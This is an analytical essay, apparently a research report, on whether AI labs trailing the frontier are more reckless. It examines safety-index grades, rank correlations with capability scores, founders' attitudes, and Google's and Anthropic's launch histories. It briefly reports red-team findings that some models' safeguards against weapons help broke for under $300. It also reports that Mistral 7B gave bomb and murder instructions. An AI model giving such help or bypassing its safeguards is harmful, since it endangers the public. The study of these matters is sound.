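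Counting broken commitments would make the leading labs look worst. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no published safety frameworks, so they had far fewer promises to break. The measure works better for tracking one lab over time, as long as researchers also count promises that the lab quietly rewrote before they could constrain it.

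Incidents involve actual harm, which good paperwork can't hide. The institute's reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its Grok model had produced sexualized images of minors, and cited lawsuits over self-harm linked to OpenAI's and Google's products. But more popular products will have more incidents at the same level of care, and incidents are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. A lab that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would still have a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

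Outsiders can also test a model's safeguards by attacking them. The research group FAR.AI measured the cost of getting four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reports similarly large differences in how models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst.

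### Adjusting for what a model can do

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's test were also more capable than the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), they scored 60 and 59 in July, while Grok 4.5 scored 54. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46 in June. This fits the claim that trailing labs are more reckless, but a weaker model may need less protection.

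To compare them fairly, researchers need the risk that remains after safeguards, which is

remaining risk = harm the model could enable without safeguards × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop.

Suppose a leader's model could enable 100 units of harm and its safeguards stop 95% of it, while a trailing lab's model could enable 10 units and its safeguards stop 60%. The leader leaves 5 units of risk and the trailing lab leaves 4, despite its much weaker safeguards. If the trailing lab then builds a model that could enable 50 units and keeps the same safeguards, the remaining risk rises to 20, and a policy that was reasonable for the old model becomes reckless.

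The harm a model could enable is hard to measure. The best evidence comes from the lab's own tests for dangerous capabilities, so a lab that skips them can't show that its model is weak in those areas. General indexes are a poor substitute. In June, tests of office work, computer terminal tasks and customer service for a bank made up half of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, and none of its tests measured help with weapons. When a lab hasn't tested a model, researchers could assume that the model is about as dangerous as the most recent equally capable one that somebody has tested.

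That suggests another comparison, between a trailing lab today and the leader when its model was equally capable. For example, we could compare GLM-5.1 with GPT-5. If Z.ai tested GLM-5.1 much less than OpenAI had tested GPT-5 eight months earlier, lower capability wouldn't excuse the difference. Z.ai would also have known more than OpenAI did then. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that uses only defenses other developers already run, so a lab that arrives later can copy them. However, a trailing lab's model may add little danger if attackers can already get the same help from a stronger one.

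Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a trailing lab that publishes its weights can create more risk than a leading lab with a much stronger model. Testing the safeguards on the trailing lab's own website would miss this risk.

### The AI Safety Index

Experts try to combine all of this in grades. The best-known grades are in the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute published the first edition, which covered six companies, in November 2024, and later editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

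For the latest edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine firms from public sources and a 35-question survey, up to 3 June 2026. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

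Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the report lists as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades depend heavily on disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in this edition, which may partly explain why its grade fell from a D to an F. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

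A large research staff also raises a lab's score. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the three leaders, but those labs still scored above the rest because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. A small lab with a weak model could hardly do as much, and it might not need to. However, the institute told reviewers to grade against absolute standards regardless of company size, so the procedure makes no adjustment for less capable models.

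Mistral objects that the index penalizes open models. It told Axios that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need. That argument holds for careful customers but not for attackers. Axios also points out that several reviewers are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Their views may have made the grades stricter for every company, and perhaps more so for Mistral, whose leaders play down the risks that worry the panel. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which measures opinions as much as conduct.

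The Future of Life Institute also intends the index to influence the companies it grades. It wants to put their reputations at stake as a counterweight to commercial pressure, and its website lists ways to improve a future score "with relatively modest effort". A lab that publishes a whistleblowing policy will score better in the next edition, whether or not its next model is safer.

### Grades set beside capability

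The grades can still show whether trailing labs did worse. The table lists them beside Epoch's scores from late May and the Artificial Analysis scores from 7 June, as copied by MEO Advisors.

| Firm | Safety score | Grade | Epoch | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 156.2 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 159.4 | 60.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 156.6 | 57.2 |
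| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 155.1 | no current model |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 149.9 | 51.4 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | 150.2 | 56.6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 147.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 146.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 135.4 | 39.2 |

A *rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n firms, and d standing for the difference between a firm's two ranks, it equals

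1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Anthropic ranks first on safety and third on Epoch's index, so its squared rank difference (d²) is 4. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and Alibaba each differ by one place between the two rankings, and the other four firms have the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 48/720, or 0.93. If safety grades and capability were unrelated, the rankings of nine firms would agree at least this closely only about once in 2,700 times.

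So in mid-2026 the trailing labs really did have worse grades. But the strength of the link depends on the firms and the index, as the following figures show:

| Firms | Capability measure | Rank correlation with safety score |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Epoch | 0.93 |
| All except Meta | Artificial Analysis | 0.86 |
| The six with Arena ratings in Stanford HAI's report | Artificial Analysis | 1.00 |
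| The same six | Epoch | 0.83 |
| The same six | Arena, March | 0.60 |
| The five American firms | Epoch | 0.70 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Artificial Analysis | 0.40 |

The six firms with Arena ratings are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their safety grades are the same in all three comparisons, but the correlation ranges from 1.0 to 0.60. Two unrelated orderings of six firms would have a correlation of 0.60 or higher 12% of the time. The low figure is mainly due to xAI, which ranked second of the six on Arena and fifth on safety.

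Outdated entries can also distort the result. In the table, Epoch's scores for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral come from 2025 models, although all three firms had newer ones by June. The only Meta models in MEO Advisors' list are from April 2025, and the better one scores 18.4. Including it would put Meta last on capability and cut the correlation from 0.86 to 0.65.

### What nine firms can't show

Some firms with nearly equal models have very different safety scores. Alibaba's best model was less than 1 point behind Google's on the Artificial Analysis index, but Google's safety score was more than twice as high. On Epoch's index, Meta was about 1 point behind Anthropic and had half Anthropic's safety score. Being behind can't explain much of these differences unless the public capability indexes badly misstate how close the firms were.

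A lab's country might explain some of the ratings. Chinese law requires security assessments before companies launch certain AI services, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for violations. A Chinese lab may therefore give a regulator test results that an American lab would publish. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. Even so, the institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own efforts.

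Comparing only American firms would remove this problem, but five firms are too few, and their correlation of 0.70 would arise by chance 12% of the time. Researchers also can't compare leading and trailing labs within China. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models at least four months behind. That may be changing, since the Chinese lab Moonshot came within 3 points of the top of the Artificial Analysis index in July.

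The nine firms aren't a random sample of labs either. The institute chose them partly by their Arena ranking on 11 April and partly to cover North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition though the company had no model in the top ten then. MiniMax and Xiaomi, two Chinese developers, scored higher than xAI in June but have no grades. If they are more careful than the trailing firms in the index, the true link is weaker than the table suggests, and if they are less careful it may be stronger.

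The trailing firms look worse on results as well as on openness, so disclosure doesn't account for the whole pattern. Grades in the domain on current harms, which relies mostly on safety benchmarks, safeguards and incidents, have a rank correlation of 0.83 with Epoch's scores when tied firms share the average of their ranks. The correlation for the domain on information sharing is 0.92. However, weaker models may do worse on safety benchmarks simply because they are weaker.

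### Whether reviewers knew who was ahead

The reviewers knew which company they were grading. The evidence sheets were specific to each company, and the institute describes no step that hid the names. Market position isn't among the 37 indicators, but experts in AI would know which companies were leading. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI.

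This knowledge could raise or lower a lab's grades. A reviewer might assume that a successful lab is also well run and give it the benefit of the doubt, or might judge a leading lab more harshly because its models can do more damage. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for either pattern.

A second panel could grade the same evidence with company names, model names and capability scores removed. Reviewers would still recognize some companies from their policies, so the organizers should ask each reviewer to guess the company. If the leading labs scored better only when reviewers recognized them, reputation would be inflating their grades. Until someone runs this test, a study of lab position should rely mainly on measures that depend less on reviewers' impressions, such as the date of a system card or the effort needed to break a safeguard.

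## Late entrants and the people who found them

A lab that starts years after its rivals starts behind them. If careless people are more likely to found labs late, trailing labs will be more reckless whether or not being behind changes anyone's behavior. Even a perfect measure of recklessness wouldn't show whether being behind caused it.

### Who enters a crowded race

People who could start an AI lab disagree about how dangerous the technology is. While the field is nearly empty, a new lab has a good chance of winning, so even a fairly worried person may think starting one is worthwhile. Once five strong labs exist, a newcomer can expect to gain much less, and the people who still go ahead will tend to be those who see little danger. They would run their lab the same way if it were in the lead.

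But worry can also be a reason to enter. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people and the existing labs are careless may start another lab so that at least one leading lab is careful. Late entry could therefore attract both the least worried people and some of the most worried. Finding out which group is larger would require looking at the actual founders.

### xAI and Mistral

By his own account, Elon Musk is among the people most worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute records that he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and that in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. In March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development. He founded xAI around the same time, according to DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X* (2023), and launched it publicly in July.

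xAI's other founders didn't look careless either. The Decoder (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was advising the company. Two cofounders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the center's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Kyle Kosic, an early employee, had a different worry. He told listeners at the launch that the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities", as reported by McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*.

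The company showed less concern about safety when it released its first product. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced the chatbot in November as "the best we could do with 2 months of training" and advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The announcement reported results from four benchmarks and a Hungarian mathematics exam, but none from safety tests, and described safeguards against catastrophic misuse as future work. But xAI first offered Grok to a limited number of American users, and the model was weak, scoring 73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

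Musk's warnings about AI are a poor guide to how his own lab behaves. He may think that AI is dangerous mainly in other people's hands. When he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, the company's lawyer implied that his safety concerns sharpened whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The lawyer was paid to discredit him, but Musk also testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI faces that risk, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports.

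Mistral better fits the idea of an unworried late entrant. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had worked at DeepMind and his two cofounders at Meta. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, he told the investor Gil that existential risk is "ill defined" and has little scientific evidence behind it. He also said Mistral had tried to "speedrun a bit because we weren't starting the first". This gives some support to the claim about trailing labs, since Mensch attributes the hurry to the late start, but he was talking about building the company, not about skipping tests.

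Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, about four months after the company started. It published the weights through a file-sharing network, so it could never withdraw them. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model would explain how to kill one's wife, and Mistral added a notice that the model had no moderation only after a safety researcher published some of its answers. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch said that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake" and that safety was the job of whoever builds an application on the model, though he thought companies like Mistral should supply tools for it. But he told Gil that Mistral had avoided generating voices and images because deepfakes were "very concerning".

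Unlike Mistral, Meta built safeguards into a similar model. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that Mistral's model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on every benchmark, so the two were roughly comparable. When asked how to make a bomb, Mistral's model gave detailed instructions and Meta's refused. Meta was also behind OpenAI, since even the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU in xAI's comparison, far below GPT-4. Being behind OpenAI therefore can't explain why Mistral left out safeguards that Meta included. The practical difference was smaller than it looks, because Meta also published its model's weights, which let users remove the safeguards.

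### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Meta

Anthropic was also a late entrant. It started in 2021, six years after OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says its founding principle was that AI should advance "human progress, not peril". It was still behind in late 2023, when its Claude 2 scored 75% on MMLU. Anthropic now has the best safety grade, but it is also in first place, so the grade is weak evidence of how it behaved while it trailed. Evidence from those earlier years, like its decision to delay the release of Claude, is more relevant.

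Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", according to Fortune (2024). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that the company has raised about $8 billion, employs roughly 50 people and hasn't published a model, product or paper. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggested that a first model was near, but none appeared.

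A lab that hasn't released a model can't have released one recklessly, and it can't appear in a capability ranking. A table of trailing labs will therefore include a late entrant that ships after four months but leave out one that is still working toward its first release. Outsiders also can't tell how carefully Safe Superintelligence treats the models it may be training in private.

| Lab | Start | Founders on extreme risk | Time to first public model |
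|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Worried, and gave safety as a reason for founding it | About two years |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk worried | About eight months |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mensch dismissive | About four months |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Worried, and gave safety as the reason for founding it | None after more than two years |

All four labs started behind, so position alone can't explain why two of them released a model within months and the others didn't. Timing might explain part of the difference. xAI and Mistral started just after ChatGPT had shown how much money a chatbot could attract, and Mistral raised €105 million within four weeks. But Safe Superintelligence started during the same boom and chose to wait, and its investors accepted that.

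Late entry can't explain Meta's D+, because its AI research dates from 2013. Its leaders' attitudes might explain the grade. The Future of Life Institute describes Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest voices against worries about existential risk at any major company. After Meta reorganized its AI leadership in 2025, it began to discuss catastrophic risks more, and its grade rose from a D. But Meta also nearly caught up with the frontier in April 2026, so either the new leaders or its stronger competitive position could account for the improvement.

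### Founding date and founding motive

The institute's scores allow a rough attempt to separate a lab's start date from its leaders' beliefs. Among the seven labs introduced earlier, the four that started by 2021 average 2.07 and the three that started in 2023 average 0.48. Grouping the labs by attitude gives a smaller difference. The four whose leaders have often warned of extreme risk (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) average 1.90, and the other three average 0.71.

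The late starters still do worse within each group. Among the labs with worried leaders, xAI scores 0.65, while the three older labs average 2.32. In the other group, Mistral and DeepSeek average 0.40, while Meta scores 1.32. So stated attitudes don't explain the poor grades of the labs that started in 2023.

The three youngest labs were also the three furthest behind on Epoch's index, so these figures can't separate the effect of a lab's age from the effect of its position. A young lab has had less time to hire safety staff and write policies, even if its founders care about both. Founders' attitudes are also uncertain. DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public, but Beijing has reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence may not reflect his views. And because the reviewers give credit for acknowledging catastrophic risk, attitudes partly determine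 the scores they are supposed to explain.

Anthropic could be a useful test case because it started late and then caught up. A panel could grade its conduct in 2022 and 2023 by the standards the institute now applies to xAI and Mistral. If Anthropic scored much better than they do while it was just as far behind, being behind would explain less of the pattern.

### How founders can inflate the gap

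Some invented figures show how much selection at founding could distort a comparison. Take 100 hasty labs and 100 cautious ones. The hasty labs are behind 70% of the time, perhaps because hasty people enter late, and the cautious labs 30% of the time. The chance that a lab's next release is reckless depends on both its character and its position:

| | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious lab | 10% | 20% |
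| Hasty lab | 40% | 50% |

Being behind raises the rate of reckless releases by 10 percentage points for both hasty and cautious labs. But of the 100 labs that are behind, 70 are hasty and 30 are cautious, and they make 35 + 6 = 41 reckless releases. Of the 100 labs that are ahead, 30 are hasty and 70 are cautious, and they make 12 + 7 = 19. The raw gap is 41% minus 19%, or 22 points, which is more than double the true effect.

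The other 12 points come from the mix of labs. The share of hasty labs is 40 points higher among labs that are behind, and a hasty lab is 30 points more likely to release recklessly than a cautious one in the same position, which gives 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. An analyst would find that 12-point gap even if being behind had no effect.

The bias reverses if cautious people tend to enter late, as at Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. If hasty labs are behind 30% of the time and cautious labs 70%, the rates are 29% for labs that are behind and 31% for labs that are ahead. Trailing labs would look slightly safer, even though being behind made each of them less safe.

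Comparing hasty labs only with hasty labs, and cautious labs only with cautious labs, gives the correct answer of 10 points, but the analyst has to know which labs are which. If the analyst went by founders' public statements and put a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, the gap within each group in the original example would be about 19 points. Sorting the labs would then remove less than a quarter of the error. Such mistakes are easy to make, since Musk's warnings, for example, would put xAI in the cautious group.

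### Staff who leave and staff who join

Employees also tend to choose labs that match their own tolerance for risk. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, people who cared deeply about safety moved from a leading lab to one that was starting behind. Moves like this make trailing labs more careful and leading labs less so, which would hide any recklessness that being behind causes.

The departures at xAI probably had the opposite effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. The cofounders were Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, and Wu, who had signed the extinction statement. Fortune (2026) later reported that nine of the 11 people who had founded xAI with Musk were gone by mid-March.

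Accounts of their reasons differ. Musk said that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites former employees who complained about missing safety standards. One of them said Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The article also mentions frustration that Grok hadn't caught up. In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

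Why cautious people left xAI matters for measuring the effect of being behind. If they left because Grok kept trailing, and xAI tested less without them, their departure was a mediator and the drop in testing is part of the effect. If they left because Musk disliked safeguards, they would probably have left even if xAI had been ahead. Kim's allegations fit either explanation, since managers can neglect safety out of conviction or because they are in a hurry. Researchers could learn more from the dates of departures. If safety staff become more likely to leave after a rival overtakes their lab, and other staff don't, the lab's position is probably part of the reason.

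Hiring can have the same effect less visibly. Mensch told Gil that Mistral wanted engineers who could do everything, and that such people tend to have a strong bias for action. After a few years of hiring and resignations, a lab's staff could come to closely share its founders' attitude to risk, and by then replacing the chief executive might change little.

### Which trailing labs people discuss

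Commentators often discuss xAI, partly because Musk is famous and partly because Grok has caused scandals. When they argue about whether lagging labs are reckless, they rarely mention IBM or Writer, which makes AI for businesses. Labs chosen as examples because they misbehaved will look reckless.

Suppose 20 labs trail the frontier and five of them are reckless. If commentators write about all five and only three of the others, their readers will hear about eight trailing labs, 63% of them reckless, when the true figure is 25%.

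Less famous labs can behave quite differently from well-known ones. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies, five of which are missing from the Future of Life Institute's index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Midjourney and Writer. All of those five except Midjourney submitted their own transparency report. Of the eight companies in both indexes, only Google, OpenAI and Meta did, so Anthropic was less cooperative here than IBM. However, a company can write a transparency report without testing its models well, and companies that sell to businesses have customers who ask for such documents. Some of these companies may also not be trying to reach the frontier, in which case they shouldn't count as trailing labs, but researchers need to set that rule before they look at how the labs behaved.

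### Evidence from before a lab fell behind

A late entrant has never been ahead, so it is hard to separate its disposition, meaning how careful it would be in any position, from the effect of being behind. But its founders usually have a record from somewhere else. Most of xAI's original team of 12 (counting Musk) had worked at Google or DeepMind, and Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. Former colleagues and old emails could show whether these people pushed for lighter testing at established labs. If they did, their haste at the new lab would probably reflect disposition. If they pushed for more testing and later changed their minds, position would be a better explanation, although owning a large share of a company can also make people impatient.

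Documents from a lab's first months, such as a pitch to investors, a first budget or a hiring plan, could also show how much safety work the founders intended before they had a model to compare with anyone else's. But founders know from the start that they will be behind, and may plan around it. Views that someone expressed years before founding a lab are better evidence. Musk's 2014 warning qualifies, but Mensch's dismissals of existential risk came after he had a trailing company to defend.

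A lab that was level with its rivals and then fell behind offers better evidence. Its records could show how long it tested each model, how many safety staff it employed and who could stop a release, both before and after it fell behind. Cuts to testing that began only after its leaders learned that a rival had passed them would suggest that falling behind made the lab less careful, whereas cuts that began while it was still level would suggest that it was already disposed to take risks.

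## When caution itself costs a lab its position

A lab's records may show that it was careful before it fell behind and hasty afterwards. They are harder to interpret if the lab fell behind because it was careful.

Suppose a lab spends three extra months testing a model this year. A rival releases a similar model first, wins the customers and the investment, and has the stronger model next year. The people who asked for the extra testing still work at the first lab, so it will probably test more than its rivals next year too. Its caution this year therefore predicts both that it will trail next year and that it will be careful while trailing.

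If caution often causes labs to fall behind, many of the trailing labs will be careful ones, which will hide the effect of being behind. Similarly, in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who preferred Safe moves tended to fall behind.

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and both held back from a full public launch. Caution was part of the reason for both, but it is hard to separate from their other reasons for delay.

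### Google from LaMDA to Bard

Google had a head start in language models. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the company later built a conversational model called LaMDA. It presented a public version called AI Test Kitchen in May 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled in April 2026 that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google may have had a higher bar for quality, according to PPC Land.

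At a December 2022 staff meeting, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The company worried about plausible but wrong answers.

Google's leaders changed course that same month. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) republishes a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. They described a "code red" after which leaders accepted more risk, thinking the public might forgive flaws in products labelled "experiments". Google scored products in several categories before release, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that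 some scores could be lower. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February (Fortune, 2023). That month an employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Another employee found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash.

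*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, recounts that in March two of Google's own reviewers tried to stop the launch of Bard. People at the company said that Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their document, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

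Safety wasn't the only reason Google had waited. Search brought in about 80% of its revenue, and Fortune (2023) described the company as wary of tampering with it, while noting that chatbots had a more obvious use for Microsoft, which sells workplace software. Search Engine Land relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's executives didn't want to upset publishers by taking traffic from their websites. The company was also slow. Before the code red, engineers could struggle to get access to Google's best models, so they often tried ideas on other companies' models first.

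A company that delays to protect its advertising business may be no more careful than its rivals about harming other people. If it falls behind, the trailing group doesn't gain a careful lab, and the delay is no reason to expect the company to act carefully later.

The speed of the change suggests that Google's standards had held the chatbot back to some extent. Google already had most of the technology, and before the launch it loosened its standard for fairness and went ahead despite its reviewers' objections. But ChatGPT had changed the business case by showing how many people wanted a chatbot and by threatening search, so leaders who had only been protecting revenue would have hurried too. The evidence suggests mixed motives but doesn't show how much of the delay came from each.

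Google's caution probably helped ChatGPT overtake it in public, and being overtaken then probably made Google less careful. Comparing Google with OpenAI in March 2023 could have missed the second effect, because some Google employees believed Bard was safer than competing chatbots even after Google rushed to release it. If they were right, Google was less careful than it had been but still more careful than the leader.

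Microsoft also overrode internal doubts. Its ethicists had raised similar concerns about chatbot technology ten months before Google's reviewers did, and Microsoft released its Bing chatbot anyway. Microsoft had access to the leading models through OpenAI but was far behind Google in search, so its conduct could count as a leader's or a laggard's, depending on whether the market is AI models or search.

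### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it trained its first version of Claude in 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei decided that summer to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

Amodei has since said that he feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported in February 2026. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in the month of the launch in 2023, gave a compatible account, stating that the company had chosen to use Claude for safety research and had begun releasing it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. The 2023 statement is better evidence because it came less than a year after the decision, but both accounts come from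 a company that benefits from a reputation for safety.

Tom Brown, another cofounder, gave a more complicated account in a 2025 interview, which InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* transcribes. Anthropic had a version of Claude running in the messaging app Slack perhaps nine months before ChatGPT came out. The founders didn't know whether they wanted to sell it or whether a launch would be good for the world. They also lacked the computer systems to serve many users, which Brown said they had put off building because they were unsure about launching.

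The missing systems may have been partly a result of caution, so they are not necessarily a rival explanation for the delay. If the founders put off building them because they feared doing harm, caution caused the delay indirectly. If they doubted that anyone would pay for a chatbot, the cause was ordinary business hesitation. Brown said nobody knew ChatGPT would be such a success, and Amodei told Fortune that when Anthropic started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money".

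Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo put the likely cost at billions of dollars. Both estimates depend on what would have happened if Anthropic had launched first. Without the systems to serve a large audience, it might have disappointed its users. The delay set Anthropic back more in customers than in technical ability. By March 2024 its Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable model available to the public.

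Anthropic's position also affected how much harm a release could do. In mid-2022, releasing Claude would have shown every competitor what was possible. Once ChatGPT had shown them, releasing a similar model added much less pressure to race. Anthropic could therefore launch Claude in March 2023 without having become any less careful. Researchers who treated the launch as a sign of haste would wrongly conclude that being overtaken had made Anthropic more reckless.

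### How careful laggards hide the effect

The invented labs from the discussion of founders show how large this distortion can be. The 100 cautious labs make reckless releases 10% of the time when they are ahead and 20% when they are behind. For the 100 hasty labs, the rates are 40% and 50%. If cautious labs are behind 70% of the time and hasty labs 30% of the time, trailing labs look 2 percentage points safer than leading ones. The result is the same whether the cautious labs started late or fell behind because of their caution.

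The size of the error depends on how strongly caution affects position:

| Cautious labs behind | Hasty labs behind | Reckless releases by labs behind | Reckless releases by labs ahead | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 41% | 19% | +22 points |
| 40% | 60% | 38% | 22% | +16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% | +10 points |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 28% | +4 points |
| 70% | 30% | 29% | 31% | −2 points |

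The true effect is +10 points in every row. The raw gap equals that effect only when cautious and hasty labs are behind equally often, and the gap disappears when cautious labs are behind two-thirds of the time. Researchers who find no gap therefore can't conclude that being behind is harmless until they have looked at why the labs are behind.

### When recklessness costs a lab its position

The top two rows of the table, where the raw gap is too large, could arise because recklessness sets a lab back. A scandal can drive away customers and staff, a regulator can block a hasty lab's product, and a model that nobody tested properly can fail.

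Staff losses provide some evidence for this. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over fairness in its AI research. Samy Bengio, who had overseen their work, and several other researchers later left for competitors, according to Insurance Journal. These departures came well before ChatGPT, so Google's falling behind it can't have caused them. The departures may have slowed Google's research, though researchers also change employers for money or more freedom.

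OpenAI's losses were more serious. Brown said that about 25 of its staff joined Anthropic within a few months of its founding, and Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. Perrigo reports that Amodei had grown worried that market incentives could undermine safety, but also that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, according to one person who spoke with him then. If safety concerns drove the departures, OpenAI's conduct helped create the rival that now leads it. Anthropic took years to pull ahead, so a study of only the first year or two after the split would have missed this effect.

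Scandals and weak products seem to do less lasting damage. xAI drew level with OpenAI in August 2026, after the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had marked it down for sexualized images. Google's public demonstration of Bard included what Fortune (2023) called a "mishap", and by May 2023 some early comparisons still rated it below ChatGPT and Bing. But Google was back at the frontier within a few years. A rich company can survive a bad launch that would ruin a small one, so this kind of reverse causation may mainly affect labs with little money.

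### How much ground caution costs

There are few direct figures on how many weeks safety work adds. Anthropic released the first Claude six months to a year after training it, but it was also trying to avoid a race, so the delay doesn't show how long tests take. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less.

Caution doesn't always require a long wait. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that tests of several new models in 2025 couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with added safeguards. Building safeguards takes time, but a lab can do some of that work while a model is still training.

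The frontier advances by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so two extra months of testing would set a lab back roughly 2.3 points. In late May 2026, a drop of that size would have moved Google from second to fourth among the nine firms in the safety index. But Z.ai was 9.5 points behind OpenAI, or about eight months. Extra testing could easily reorder the leading labs, but only a very long delay could explain the gap between them and most of the trailing labs. If researchers count a lab as behind only when the gap is at least three months, a two-month delay won't put a leading lab in the trailing group by itself.

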